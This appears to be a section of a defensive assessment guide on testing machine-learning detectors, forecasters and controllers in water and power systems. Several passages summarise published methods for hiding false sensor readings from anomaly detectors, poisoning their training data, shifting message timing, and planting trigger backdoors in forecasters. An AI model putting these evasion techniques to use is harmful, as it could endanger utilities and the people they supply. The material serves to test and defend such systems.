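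The assessor should then repeat the check with important lines and meters out of service. If a storm disables the third meter in the example, two readings remain for two unknowns. Any pair of readings then fits perfectly, so the residual is always zero. An attacker can falsify a single reading without knowing anything about *H*, and the control-room screen might show no alarm.

Next, the assessor adds calculated changes to recorded data and runs the altered data through the real AC estimator and any learned model that uses its output. The changes should include a single false reading, a coordinated change of the form *a* = *Hc*, a slow drift and a clock error. For each change, the assessor records whether an alarm sounded, how wrong the estimate became and what the learned model would have done. When a supplier quotes a detection rate, the assessor should ask which of these changes the supplier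 tested and how many false alarms the detector produced.

If false readings could still pass unnoticed, the utility can secure more readings or add a sensor that uses a separate clock and data path from the others. Until it does, operators need a short list of measurements that someone can confirm independently, such as by checking a gauge on site or calling a neighbouring grid operator, and a rule for when to request confirmation.

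## Testing learned anomaly detectors

The residual alarm in a grid control centre works because engineers know the equations that connect the readings. Most plants have no complete set of equations for how their pumps, valves, flows and chemical readings affect one another. A learned anomaly detector estimates those relationships from past data and raises an alarm when new readings depart from them.

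An assessor has no equations for working out what a learned anomaly detector will miss, and so has to find out by experiment. The result depends heavily on who designs the experiment, because a detector that catches nearly every random fault may still miss a carefully chosen change.

### From normal readings to an alarm

Developers usually train these detectors on normal operation alone, because plants record plenty of it and very few attacks. A forecasting detector predicts the next reading of each sensor from the recent readings of all of them. A reconstruction detector compresses the current readings into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from that list. It rebuilds them badly when they don't fit the patterns it learned. In both designs, the residual is the gap between the reported value and the value the model predicts or rebuilds.

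Some sensors are noisier than others, so the detector rescales each residual before comparing them. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a widely studied forecasting detector, uses a score that Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, write in essence as

*s* = (|*x* − *x̂*| − median) / IQR.

Here *x* is the reading and *x̂* is the forecast. The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the spread of the middle half) describe that sensor's errors over time. If the forecast for a tank's level is 4.01 metres and the sensor reports 4.10, the error is 9 centimetres. With a median error of 1 centimetre and an IQR of 2 centimetres, the score is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The detector raises an alarm if the highest score across all sensors exceeds a threshold.

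Developers set the threshold using normal data held back from training. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for water treatment data, puts it at the 99th percentile of the held-back scores, so about one normal score in a hundred will exceed it. Xaviar and Ardakanian put it at the highest error in the held-back data. This higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets an attacker cause larger errors without triggering an alarm.

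### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate costs

A detector that produces one score a minute produces 1,440 a day. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 14 of them will be false alarms, or one every hour and 40 minutes.

The same false-alarm rate can mean very different workloads for operators. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tuned detectors to a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on two water networks. One network supplied readings every 15 minutes and the other every second, which works out at about one false alarm a day for the first and 864 for the second. Operators of the second would see fewer separate alarms than that, because flagged seconds tend to come in runs. A supplier's "1 per cent" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the interval between scores.

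Real attacks are also rare. Suppose a plant suffers one hour-long attack a year, and its detector flags 80 per cent of attack minutes and 1 per cent of normal ones. Over the year it will flag 48 attack minutes and about 5,250 normal ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged minutes will be part of an attack.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Researchers usually report an F1 score,

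F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the attack readings that the detector caught, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the attack readings that it missed. If 12 per cent of the readings came from attacks, a typical share for a benchmark, the detector in the example would have an F1 of 0.85. At the plant with one attack a year, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.02.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) warns that operators who receive too many false alarms may switch the detector off or ignore it. A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would cut 14 false alarms a day to about one a week. The real improvement is smaller because ordinary disturbances often last more than a minute. The rule also delays every true alarm and misses very short attacks.

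Some alarms are correct but leave the cause unclear. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), which describes a live exercise at a water treatment testbed, mentions a few motorised valves that occasionally failed. A detector built on physical rules could recognise the abnormal behaviour but not whether wear or an intruder had caused it. The staff at the smaller Polish heat plant had the same difficulty with a controller that had stopped altogether.

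### The SWaT testbed

That exercise took place at the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, which also supplied the data for much of this research. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) describes it as "scaled-down but fully operational". Its six stages take in raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it, remove chlorine, purify it by reverse osmosis and distribute it. The testbed produces 5 gallons a minute, according to *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly 1 per cent of what the town with the hilltop tank uses.

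The main dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days during which staff launched 36 hand-designed attacks. Some attacks were meant to overflow or empty a tank, and others to burst pipes or stop filtration. In an early comparison of two detectors, Inoue and colleagues found that a neural network gave fewer false alarms, but a simpler method caught slightly more anomalies.

The process drifted even within 11 days. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) noticed that readings from a water conductivity sensor soon left the range seen in training, even without an attack. They dropped the chemical sensors and kept the data on flows, levels, pumps and valves. Some other researchers had rescaled the test data using statistics from the test period. That removes the drift, but it uses information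 that a detector in service would not yet have.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

Zizzo and colleagues then tested evasion. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely, had an accurate model of the plant, and could replace the readings some sensors sent to the detector. Their detector, a forecasting network, caught 24 of 34 attacks when it monitored 12 sensors (the researchers had merged two pairs of the original 36 attacks). They hid 23 of those 24 by altering the readings of 2.87 sensors on average.

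Adding pump and valve measurements to the detector made evasion a little harder. With 26 measurements, the detector caught 29 attacks, and the researchers hid 27 of them by altering an average of 3.74 measurements. Attacks that raised alarms on more sensors were harder to hide. With 12 sensors, hiding an attack that raised alarms on fewer than six required altering 1.4 sensors on average, compared with 5.63 for the other attacks.

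The attacks also depended partly on the attacker's knowledge of the exact detector. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector of the same design, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks still went undetected with the 12 sensors, and 15 of 27 with the 26 measurements. Retraining a detector therefore disrupts some prepared attacks, but too few to rely on.

These results assume that the attacker can send the detector one set of readings while the plant's controllers receive another. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the detector and the controller received the same readings, and researchers found no effective evasion even with full knowledge of the detector. In that arrangement, a false reading has to look normal and also make the controller do damage. An assessor should therefore find out where the detector gets its data. If the detector's data takes a different path from the controller's,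 comparing the two copies is an easy additional check.

Erba and colleagues studied how the physics of the plant constrains an attacker. An attacker can try to hide an attack by replaying yesterday's normal readings. On a simulated water network with 43 measurements, this hid everything when the attacker controlled all 43, but replaying fewer than about 95 per cent of them usually raised more alarms than no concealment at all. Yesterday's tank level did not match today's flows, so the combined readings looked abnormal.

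Methods that preserved these relationships hid attacks much better. On WADI, a water distribution testbed with 82 sensors in use, changing the readings from four sensors reduced the share of attack readings caught from 68 per cent to 12 per cent. Erba and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew nothing about the detector's design but had learned normal behaviour from intercepted readings. This attacker reduced the share caught to 31 per cent when controlling every sensor, and to 36 per cent when controlling only those connected to one PLC. Keeping the detector's design secret is therefore weak protection if an intruder can read the plant's data.

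### Changing the neighbours, or only the timing

More recent detectors such as GDN learn a graph of which sensors tend to move together, then forecast each sensor's reading from its neighbours. This helps the detector flag a reading that is inconsistent with the rest of the plant, but false readings from the neighbours can distort the forecast. Xaviar and Ardakanian tested this with GDN and a newer version, TopoGDN, on SWaT and WADI. They left a protected target sensor alone and altered five others.

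| Detector and testbed | F1, no attack | F1, five random sensors altered | F1, five chosen sensors altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The attacker knew the sensor graph and could query the detector, but did not know its internal parameters. The attacker could shift each altered reading by up to a tenth of that sensor's range. For a tank whose recorded level runs from 3 to 5 metres, that is 20 centimetres, which a separate check on flows might catch. The F1 scores reflect both hidden attacks and false alarms provoked by the altered readings, so they don't show how many attacks would have gone unnoticed. Even so, the results suggest that protecting one critical level sensor is not enough if the utility leaves the sensors around it open.

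Graph-based detectors that monitor computer networks have a similar weakness. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) found that adding two fake connections to one set of network logs was enough to hide every attack event from one detector, although in another test 50 were not enough.

An attacker may be able to evade a detector by changing when messages arrive, without changing any values in them. Many network detectors divide time into windows and calculate statistics for each, such as the number of messages. For example, a detector might use two-second windows and treat more than four messages as suspicious. If an attacker sends six messages in one window, the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker delays the last two by a fraction of a second so that they fall into the next window, the detector counts four and then two, and raises no alarm.

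Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, shifted messages in recorded industrial network traffic by up to a second to test whether attacks would escape detection. They did not alter the messages' contents or query the detector. For one kind of slow denial-of-service attack, three detectors missed between 85 and 96 per cent of the time windows they had previously flagged. For several other attacks, including scanning and password guessing in one dataset, they missed about 1 per cent or less. The method works only when an attack spans several windows and its messages fall near the boundaries. Part of the success came from windows that the shift left empty, so the detector had nothing to classify.

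Checking for clock drift is a partial defence. In trials by Ennaji and colleagues, 92 per cent of the altered traffic passed such a check when time shifts were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34 per cent did when the limit was a full second. The trials tested detectors of network traffic, so the figures don't apply to detectors that read tank levels and flows. Still, an assessor can run a simple version of the test on either kind by moving the window boundaries by half a window and counting how many decisions change.

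### When the training data contain attacks

Data poisoning, unlike evasion, alters the detector itself by changing what it treats as normal. This can happen by accident if someone exports last year's readings to train the detector without removing a period when the plant was under attack.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT data. They corrupted the training data, which is meant to contain only normal readings, in one of three ways: adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or adding small random errors to normal readings. The corruption amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training set. They ran each combination three times and tested every detector on clean data.

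The table groups the detectors by how they decide what is abnormal. "Missed" is the share of attack readings that a detector trained on clean data failed to flag.

| What the detector compares a reading with | Detectors | Clean F1 | Missed | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its nearest neighbours in the training data | LOF, KNN, ABOD | 0.85–0.88 | 14–23% | 0.65–0.67 |
| A neural network's reconstruction | AE, LSTM-AE | 0.87–0.88 | 20% | 0.30–0.44 |
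| Clusters, or a robust average | CBLOF, MCD | 0.73–0.75 | 32–39% | 0.13–0.18 |
| A broad pattern or boundary fitted to the normal data | PCA, SVM | 0.81 | 29–31% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Histograms or random partitions | HBOS, IForest | 0.73–0.77 | 34–42% | 0.00–0.01 |

The detectors that scored highest with clean training data were mostly those that degraded most when it contained attack readings. Adding random attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the training set reduced ABOD's F1 from 0.87 to about 0.31 and LSTM-AE's from 0.88 to about 0.44. All three nearest-neighbour detectors missed more than 70 per cent of attack readings in at least one setting. PCA's F1 started at 0.81 and never fell below about 0.77.

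The way the detectors work explains much of this. KNN scores a reading by its distance from the fifth-nearest reading in the training data. If the training data contain five readings from an attack, readings from a similar attack later have close neighbours and look normal. PCA describes the whole training set with a few broad patterns, which a small share of stray readings barely changes. Because these patterns are broad, PCA also misses more attacks even when the training data are clean. Isolation forest (IForest) did no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed 42 per cent of attack readings even with clean data.

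The design of the experiment may partly explain the size of the worst falls. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so two readings taken a second apart could be divided between the training and test data. Attack readings added to the training data might then be almost identical to those in the test data, which would hurt nearest-neighbour methods most. The random injections also drew on the full range of recorded attacks, whereas a mistake in a real archive would more likely leave in one event. The low sensitivity to random errors is reassuring only for errors of that kind and size, not for a sensor that someone has biased steadily for months.

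Ozbek and colleagues also assumed clean validation data. After each contaminated training run, they reset the alarm threshold using correctly labelled data that included known attacks. Few utilities have recordings of attacks on their own plant. If the threshold were set using data from the same corrupted archive, it could also be wrong, and the detector might do worse than the table indicates.

Before choosing a detector for its score on clean data, a utility can add a known disturbance to a copy of the training data, retrain the detector and see how far the score falls. In this study, PCA took 1.5 seconds to train and the slowest detector took less than five minutes, so training time is not much of an obstacle.

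### Detectors that keep learning

Some plants regularly retrain their detectors on new data to keep up with drift, which gives an attacker repeated chances to influence them. But if a plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, each false reading has to pass the current detector before it can influence the next one. The contamination study did not have this restriction.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) treats the poisoning of a detector's training data as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false training data that make a planned attack look as normal as possible to the retrained detector. Both the false data and genuine normal data must stay below the alarm threshold, because a sudden run of false alarms would give the attacker away. The PLC receives the same false readings as the detector.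 Kravchik and colleagues found two methods that worked on both artificial data and data from a real industrial system, assuming the attacker knew the detector fully.

An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than models that classify images or malware. The two findings are compatible, since an attack can be harder to carry out and still succeed.

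The hilltop tank shows why the retraining schedule matters. Suppose the detector tolerates an error of 5 centimetres, and each retraining fully resets its baseline to the latest false level. An attacker who wants to hide an error of 1.5 metres needs 30 retrainings. That takes two and a half years if the utility retrains monthly, but only a month if it retrains daily. It would probably take longer in practice, because old readings usually stay in the training set for a while. Frequent retraining keeps the detector accurate as the plant changes, but it also speeds up this kind of attack.

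The utility can limit the damage by running a frozen copy of an old detector beside the current one. When the two disagree by more than a set amount, a technician goes up the hill to read the mechanical gauge. Some of these trips will only confirm that a new pump has changed the flows, which seems acceptable.

### The visibility margin

Random faults and deliberate attacks test different things, and a measure published in October 2026 makes the difference precise. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, define a visibility margin as the least detector evidence that an attacker must reveal per unit of harm. In its simplest form,

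Γ = min ‖*Jb*‖, over all changes *b* for which *u*ᵀ*b* = 1.

The list *b* contains small changes to the readings that the attacker controls. The table *J* shows how much each change moves each of the detector's residuals, so ‖*Jb*‖ is the overall size of the evidence in the residuals. The list *u* gives the harm caused by each unit of change, where harm means moving another model's output in a dangerous direction. The condition *u*ᵀ*b* = 1 fixes the total harm at one unit. The full definition also weights the residuals by their normal noise.

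Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and the utility uses their average to control the pump. The detector checks the difference between the two sensors. It also compares their average with the flow meters, but gives this comparison little weight, so an error of 1 metre in the average produces a residual of only 0.1.

An attacker who controls one sensor has to change its reading by 2 metres to move the average by 1 metre. The residuals are 2 and 0.1, so the margin is about 2.0. An attacker who controls both sensors can raise each reading by 1 metre. The residuals are 0 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.1. If the alarm sounds at 0.2, the first attacker can move the average by about 10 centimetres without triggering it, while the second can move it by almost 2 metres.

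Without the comparison with the flow meters, the second margin would be zero. Chebolu and colleagues call this a blind spot, and it is the learned detector's version of the hidden change *a* = *Hc* in a power grid. When the margin is above zero, a computer can find it directly from

Γ² = 1 / (*u*ᵀ*A*⁺*u*), where *A* = *J*ᵀ*J*

and *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A*, a form of inverse that exists even when *A* has no ordinary one. One calculation took about 85 microseconds.

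Chebolu and colleagues tested the measure on data from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Other models had the task of judging the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump or accumulator from the same data. One detector caught 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. But it had a blind direction in 64.7 per cent of the audited pairings of a task with a group of one to four channels. In those pairings, an attacker who altered the group's channels could start to shift the other model's judgement without moving the detector's residuals, at least if the changes were small.

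Much of this came from the detector's design, which reduced 85 summary statistics to eight residuals. The attacker could adjust both the scale and the offset of each channel, so controlling four channels gave eight independent adjustments. A detector with only four residuals cannot track eight adjustments, and versions with four were blind in at least 98.9 per cent of combinations. The version that kept all 85 residuals had no blind combination.

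A detector can be unsafe even if it has no exact blind spot. GDN and another learned detector, TranAD, had none, but their margins ranged from below 0.02 to more than 1,000, so some harmful changes would leave almost no evidence. Adding an independent check on the data can never reduce the margin. In a second test, on crop data, adding two direct checks removed all six of a detector's blind spots.

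The margin is most useful for deciding what to check first. In a trial with 680 cases, 94 of them real failures, the ten cases with the lowest margins typically included four failures, while ten randomly chosen cases typically included none. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each channel affected the harmful output, also found four. The margin adds an explanation of why a case is vulnerable, but it describes only small changes around one operating condition. Across all conditions and attacks on the rig, it had almost no correlation with the harm that followed, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a probability of failure.

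### Running the test on a plant's own detector

The assessor first splits the plant's data by time, using the earliest block to train the detector, a later block to set its threshold, and the last block to test the detector with that threshold fixed. If the data allow, the test block should include a season that the training block lacks, because a detector trained on data from May to September may flag the first frost as an attack.

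An assessor can find out which part of a detector failed by reusing its stored residuals and changing only the rule that turns them into alarms, as *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) does with five detectors. If a new rule catches the attack without many more false alarms, the model was adequate and the threshold or waiting period was the problem. If no rule works, the residuals do not contain enough evidence, and the plant probably needs another sensor.

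The attacks should become harder in stages, starting with random errors and replayed readings. The assessor then assumes the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its threshold, and searches offline for changes that would hide real damage. The next tests use delayed messages and contaminated training data, including a run in which the data used to set the threshold are also contaminated. The dependency graph shows which readings one intruder could alter together, such as everything behind one PLC, so it is a better basis for choosing which readings to alter than an arbitrary number of sensors.

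Every simulated attack must also be physically possible. The tank's pump cannot raise the level by more than 2 metres an hour, even if the town uses no water. A fixed rule can easily catch an attack that needs a faster rise, so including one would overstate the detector's performance. The assessor should also record which attacks such rules catch by themselves, because detecting those attacks does not show that the detector adds anything to the rules.

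Accuracy scores can rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose an attacker makes a tank's level reading 1.5 metres too low for five hours, starting when the real depth is 5 metres and the pump is running. Without the float switch, the tank overflows after 75 minutes. One detector raises the alarm at minute 90 and keeps it on to the end, so it flags 70 per cent of the attack. Another flags only minutes 10 to 20, about 3 per cent of the attack. The second detector scores much lower but is far more useful, because its alarm starts 65 minutes before the overflow, which leaves time to stop the pump.

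Some researchers use "point adjustment", which credits a detector with the whole attack if it flags any moment of it. Both detectors would then score 100 per cent, so the scores would still not show the difference between them. The assessor should instead report false alarms per day, the time from the start of each attack to the first alarm, and the harm done by then, in units such as metres of water or hours without supply. For attacks that raise no alarm, the report should give the worst harm the assessor could cause.

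Results from SWaT or a hydraulic rig cannot supply these figures for a working plant. SWaT's main dataset covers no change of season, and its attacks were designed by the testbed's staff for a process that treats about a cubic metre of water an hour. A large waterworks has more sensors that might contradict a false reading, but also more maintenance, faults and unusual days that could hide one. The testbed results also don't show how often attackers will try evasion or how operators will respond to an alarm at night. A utility can learn about false alarms and operators' responses by running the detector alongside its existing alarms for a year before relying on it, with staff recording the cause of each alarm when they can find one.

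## Testing forecasting models, automatic controllers and language-model agents

An attacker who misleads a model that plans pumping, switches equipment or advises operators can cause damage through the model's output, whereas a plant whose anomaly detector fails loses a warning. The size of an error is often a poor guide to the harm it causes, so an assessor has to trace a wrong output through to its effect on the pump or breaker.

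A forecasting model usually affects equipment through a schedule, while a learned controller sets the equipment directly. A language-model agent can take any action its permissions allow.

### How small changes add up in a forecast

The waterworks' demand forecaster uses recent readings and a weather forecast to predict hourly demand, which is used to set the pump schedule. Weather data are often the easiest input to falsify, because they come from an outside company over a network that the utility doesn't control.

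Suppose the waterworks' forecast of tomorrow's total demand falls by 4 cubic metres for each degree taken off any one of the 24 hourly temperatures. Random errors of half a degree in each hour mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about 10 cubic metres. An attacker who lowers all 24 temperatures by half a degree moves it by

24 × 0.5 × 4 = 48 cubic metres.

No single temperature looks odd, but the effect is almost five times as large. The half degree is the attack budget, the most that the attacker will change any one input. The effect is harmless here because 48 cubic metres is less than half a metre of depth in the tank, and the PLC corrects for it during the day.

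In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so there is no fixed figure like the 4 in this example. But an attacker who has the network can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each input, and then push every input in the more harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* sign(∇*L*).

Here *ε* is the budget, *L* measures the damage, and ∇*L* lists how fast *L* changes with each input. Stronger attacks repeat this in small steps. An outsider can estimate ∇*L* by sending the model slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs.

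### When a bad forecast only costs money

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) traced the effect of such an attack on the electricity bill. They trained a neural network on German market data to predict the next day's hourly prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A program then scheduled simulated industrial plants, such as an aluminium smelter, to run when the predicted prices were low. The attacker had complete knowledge of the network. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person inspecting the inputs could miss changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

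One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. Another was designed to flip the day's price curve, so that cheap hours looked expensive. The second attack cost the plants more, even though the first caused forecast errors two to three times as large.

A price forecast with smaller errors can lead to a more expensive pumping schedule. Suppose power costs €40 per megawatt-hour at night and €100 in the morning. A forecast of €90 and €150 is wrong by €50 each time, but the pump still runs at night. A forecast of €75 and €65 is wrong by only €35 each time, but it moves the pumping to the morning, which costs an extra €60 per megawatt-hour.

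The table gives the results of the price-flipping attack for November 2024.

| Simulated plant | Saving from flexible scheduling, no attack | Extra cost, budget 0.1 | Extra cost, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With the smaller attack budget, every plant kept more than 90 per cent of its savings. The larger budget turned the aluminium smelter's savings into a loss, but left jumps in the data that a person could easily see. The attack did more harm in winter than in summer, when solar power gives the price curve a shape that is hard to reverse. Kortmann and Cramer call their price-flipping method rather simple and think that better methods might cost the plants more.

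### When a bad forecast stops the service

In that experiment, false prices could do no more than waste money, because the scheduler still kept the plant within all its physical limits. A wrong demand forecast is more dangerous because the scheduler uses the forecast to match supply with demand, and the resulting plan may be impossible to carry out.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, tested an attack on the demand forecasts used to restore power in the hours after a blackout. They simulated a 123-bus distribution network that operators restore as four microgrids, which are sections that local generators can supply on their own. Neural networks predicted demand from the previous 72 hours of data. The attacker altered a few weather entries, and the researchers then tested the resulting restoration plan against the true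 demand.

Altering four entries left 81 per cent of demand unmet in the worst-hit microgrid. Altering six left 22 per cent unmet in a second, and altering eight left about 1 per cent unmet in a third. The fourth microgrid recovered fully.

Very small errors caused these failures. In a run with eight altered entries, the plan for the worst-hit microgrid expected 2,822 kilowatts of demand at the second stage, but actual demand was 2,844. The same microgrid had covered a 21-kilowatt gap at the first stage, when its balancing power sources could still adjust freely. At the second stage, a limit on how quickly those sources could change their output prevented them from covering the 22-kilowatt gap.

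In this simulation, failure means the computer found no way to serve the planned demand within the limits. A real crew might disconnect some customers and try again. Chao and colleagues don't state how much each weather entry could be changed, so an assessor can't tell how visible the changes would be. Their main remedy is to keep more balancing power in reserve, which would also help against ordinary forecasting errors.

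### Forecasters with a hidden trigger

An attacker who can alter a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast solar and other local power. They chose the false forecasts for the disruption they would cause to grid operation rather than for the size of the error.

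When a scheduler used the triggered forecasts to plan generation and storage, its plans cost on average 18.5 per cent more than the best possible plan, compared with 1.3 per cent more when it used a clean model's forecasts. In one simulated case, the forecast overestimated solar power. The batteries then held too little energy for the evening, so the network bought power at peak prices and cut back electric car charging.

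On ordinary data, the poisoned model was nearly as accurate as a clean one. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing on the poisoned data. A utility that judges a forecaster by its accuracy on last year's records would therefore probably accept this one. But the attacker needs write access to the training data and later to the live inputs, and the utility can restrict access to either.

### Repairing the inputs, and testing a forecaster

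Rejecting suspicious data can leave the scheduler with no forecast. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to repair the readings instead. When their detector rejects a stretch of meter data, the program finds a similar clean stretch from the same customer's past and uses it to decide how much of the new signal to smooth away. The detector's F1 score was above 0.91 for both attacks on all three datasets, and the repair removed up to 83 per cent of the error the attacks had added to the inputs. Detection and repair took about 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16-millisecond limit that the researchers took from an industry standard.

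Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how their defence worked but not its exact settings. They designed it to tolerate genuine changes in demand, but any repair based on past data might smooth away an unprecedented surge. An assessor should therefore also test such a tool on data from a real heatwave.

To test a forecasting model, the assessor alters recorded inputs within stated limits, runs the real scheduling program on the resulting forecast, and checks the schedule against what happened. The assessor should report the extra cost, the supply lost and any physical limits broken, as well as the forecast error. The recordings should cover the hottest week, the coldest week and the recovery from an outage.

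The waterworks can also compare the model's forecast with its simple rule, "the same as this day last week", which uses no weather data. If the two forecasts of the daily total differ by more than, say, 15 per cent, the scheduler can keep the fixed 3 and 5 metre levels until someone has checked the inputs. This comparison would not catch the 48-cubic-metre change, but the tank can absorb an error of that size.

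### Why a controller's mistakes carry forward

A learned controller takes in the state of the process and returns an action. If its developer uses reinforcement learning, each trial action earns a reward, for example a higher score when voltages stay near normal. From these rewards the controller learns to estimate the value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

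The immediate reward is *r*, the next state is *s*′, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in that state. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. In operation, the controller picks the action with the highest value. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) describes research that applies the method to forming microgrids after a disaster, sending out mobile energy sources and scheduling repair crews.

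An attacker who falsifies the state can make the controller choose a bad action, which changes the process and therefore the next input. An hour of unnecessary pumping leaves the tank 0.8 metres fuller, whereas a wrong weather figure has no effect on the next day's weather. If the false reading lasts only that hour, the controller will then receive the true level and can stop the pump, but a tank that was nearly full will already have overflowed.

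### Tests on voltage control and grid switching

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller to keep voltages within 5 per cent of normal on a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. The controller set the inverters, batteries and other devices that affect voltage once an hour. An attacker with full knowledge of the controller could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, apparently on a scale where normal voltage is 1. The researchers then trained new controllers on attacked readings, a method called adversarial training.

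The table shows the number of voltage violations in 50 simulated days.

| What the controller saw in training | No attack | One-step attack | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings only | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Repeated small steps | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training clearly helped, and it also improved the controller's score when there was no attack. But the zeros apply only to attacks of the size used in training and to two closely related attack methods. The original controller was also a weak starting point, with 650 violations even when not under attack.

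On the original controller, the one-step attack reduced the average score more than the repeated attack did but caused far fewer voltage violations. An assessor should therefore count violations of operating limits directly rather than rely on the score the developer chose for training.

The timing of an attack also matters. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a program that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how substations connect them. The tests used a 14-bus network in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, and ran for up to 28 simulated days. They falsified the program's inputs but did not alter the simulated grid.

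The program's total score and the time before a grid failure mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal under random measurement errors or calculated changes of up to 10 per cent at every step. Both measures fell below 30 per cent when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chose when to act. This attacker had another advantage besides timing, because it could replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check might catch.

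After some disturbances, the program returned the grid to its normal course. This took about 20 steps (100 minutes) in one example and about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) in another. Both runs would count as recoveries, but control-room operators would view them very differently.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments in Grid2Op, also found that such programs struggle under attack. It describes the gap between the simulator's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. A test of a utility's controller should therefore use a simulation of that utility's network. It should include an attacker trained against that controller and at least one kind of attack that the developer did not use in training. Some attacks should start at bad moments, such as when the tank is nearly full or a line is out of service.

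### Safety filters and false readings

A safety filter is a fixed rule that sits between the controller and the equipment. It predicts the result of each proposed action and blocks any that would take the process outside its limits. For the tank, the predicted level after an hour is

*h*′ = *h* + (*q* − *d*)/100,

where *h* is the present level in metres, *q* is the pump's flow and *d* is the town's use, both in cubic metres an hour. Suppose the filter requires *h*′ to stay between 2.5 and 5.5 metres. At a level of 5 metres and average use, running the pump would give 5.8, so the filter blocks it. This works however badly the controller has chosen, provided that *h* is right.

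If the level sensor reads 1.5 metres too low when the real level is 5.3 metres, the filter receives 3.8, predicts 4.6 and lets the pump run. An hour later the real level would be 6.1 metres, so the tank overflows. If the sensor reads too high, the filter blocks the pump while the town runs out of water.

The usual answer is a safety margin. If the reading may be wrong by up to *e* metres, the filter should require

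2.5 + *e* ≤ *h*′ ≤ 5.5 − *e*.

With *e* = 0.2, the controller still has a usable range of 2.6 metres, but with *e* = 1.5 it has none. By the same arithmetic, a permitted voltage range of 0.95 to 1.05 leaves no usable range once readings may be wrong by 0.05, and Chung and Zhang's attacker could apparently shift them by twice as much. Tjhay and colleagues based their 10 per cent limit on an earlier claim that state estimation on an AC grid cannot detect smaller changes. The claim won't hold equally for every grid, but where it is even roughly true, a filter that takes its readings from the estimator may approve dangerous actions.

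Margins therefore cover ordinary sensor error, but protecting against larger errors requires a measurement that the attacker can't reach. The tank's float switch at 5.6 metres provides such a measurement for overflow. A limit on how many times an hour the controller may switch a device works without measuring the process. It won't prevent every harmful action, but it can slow the damage and give staff time to notice.

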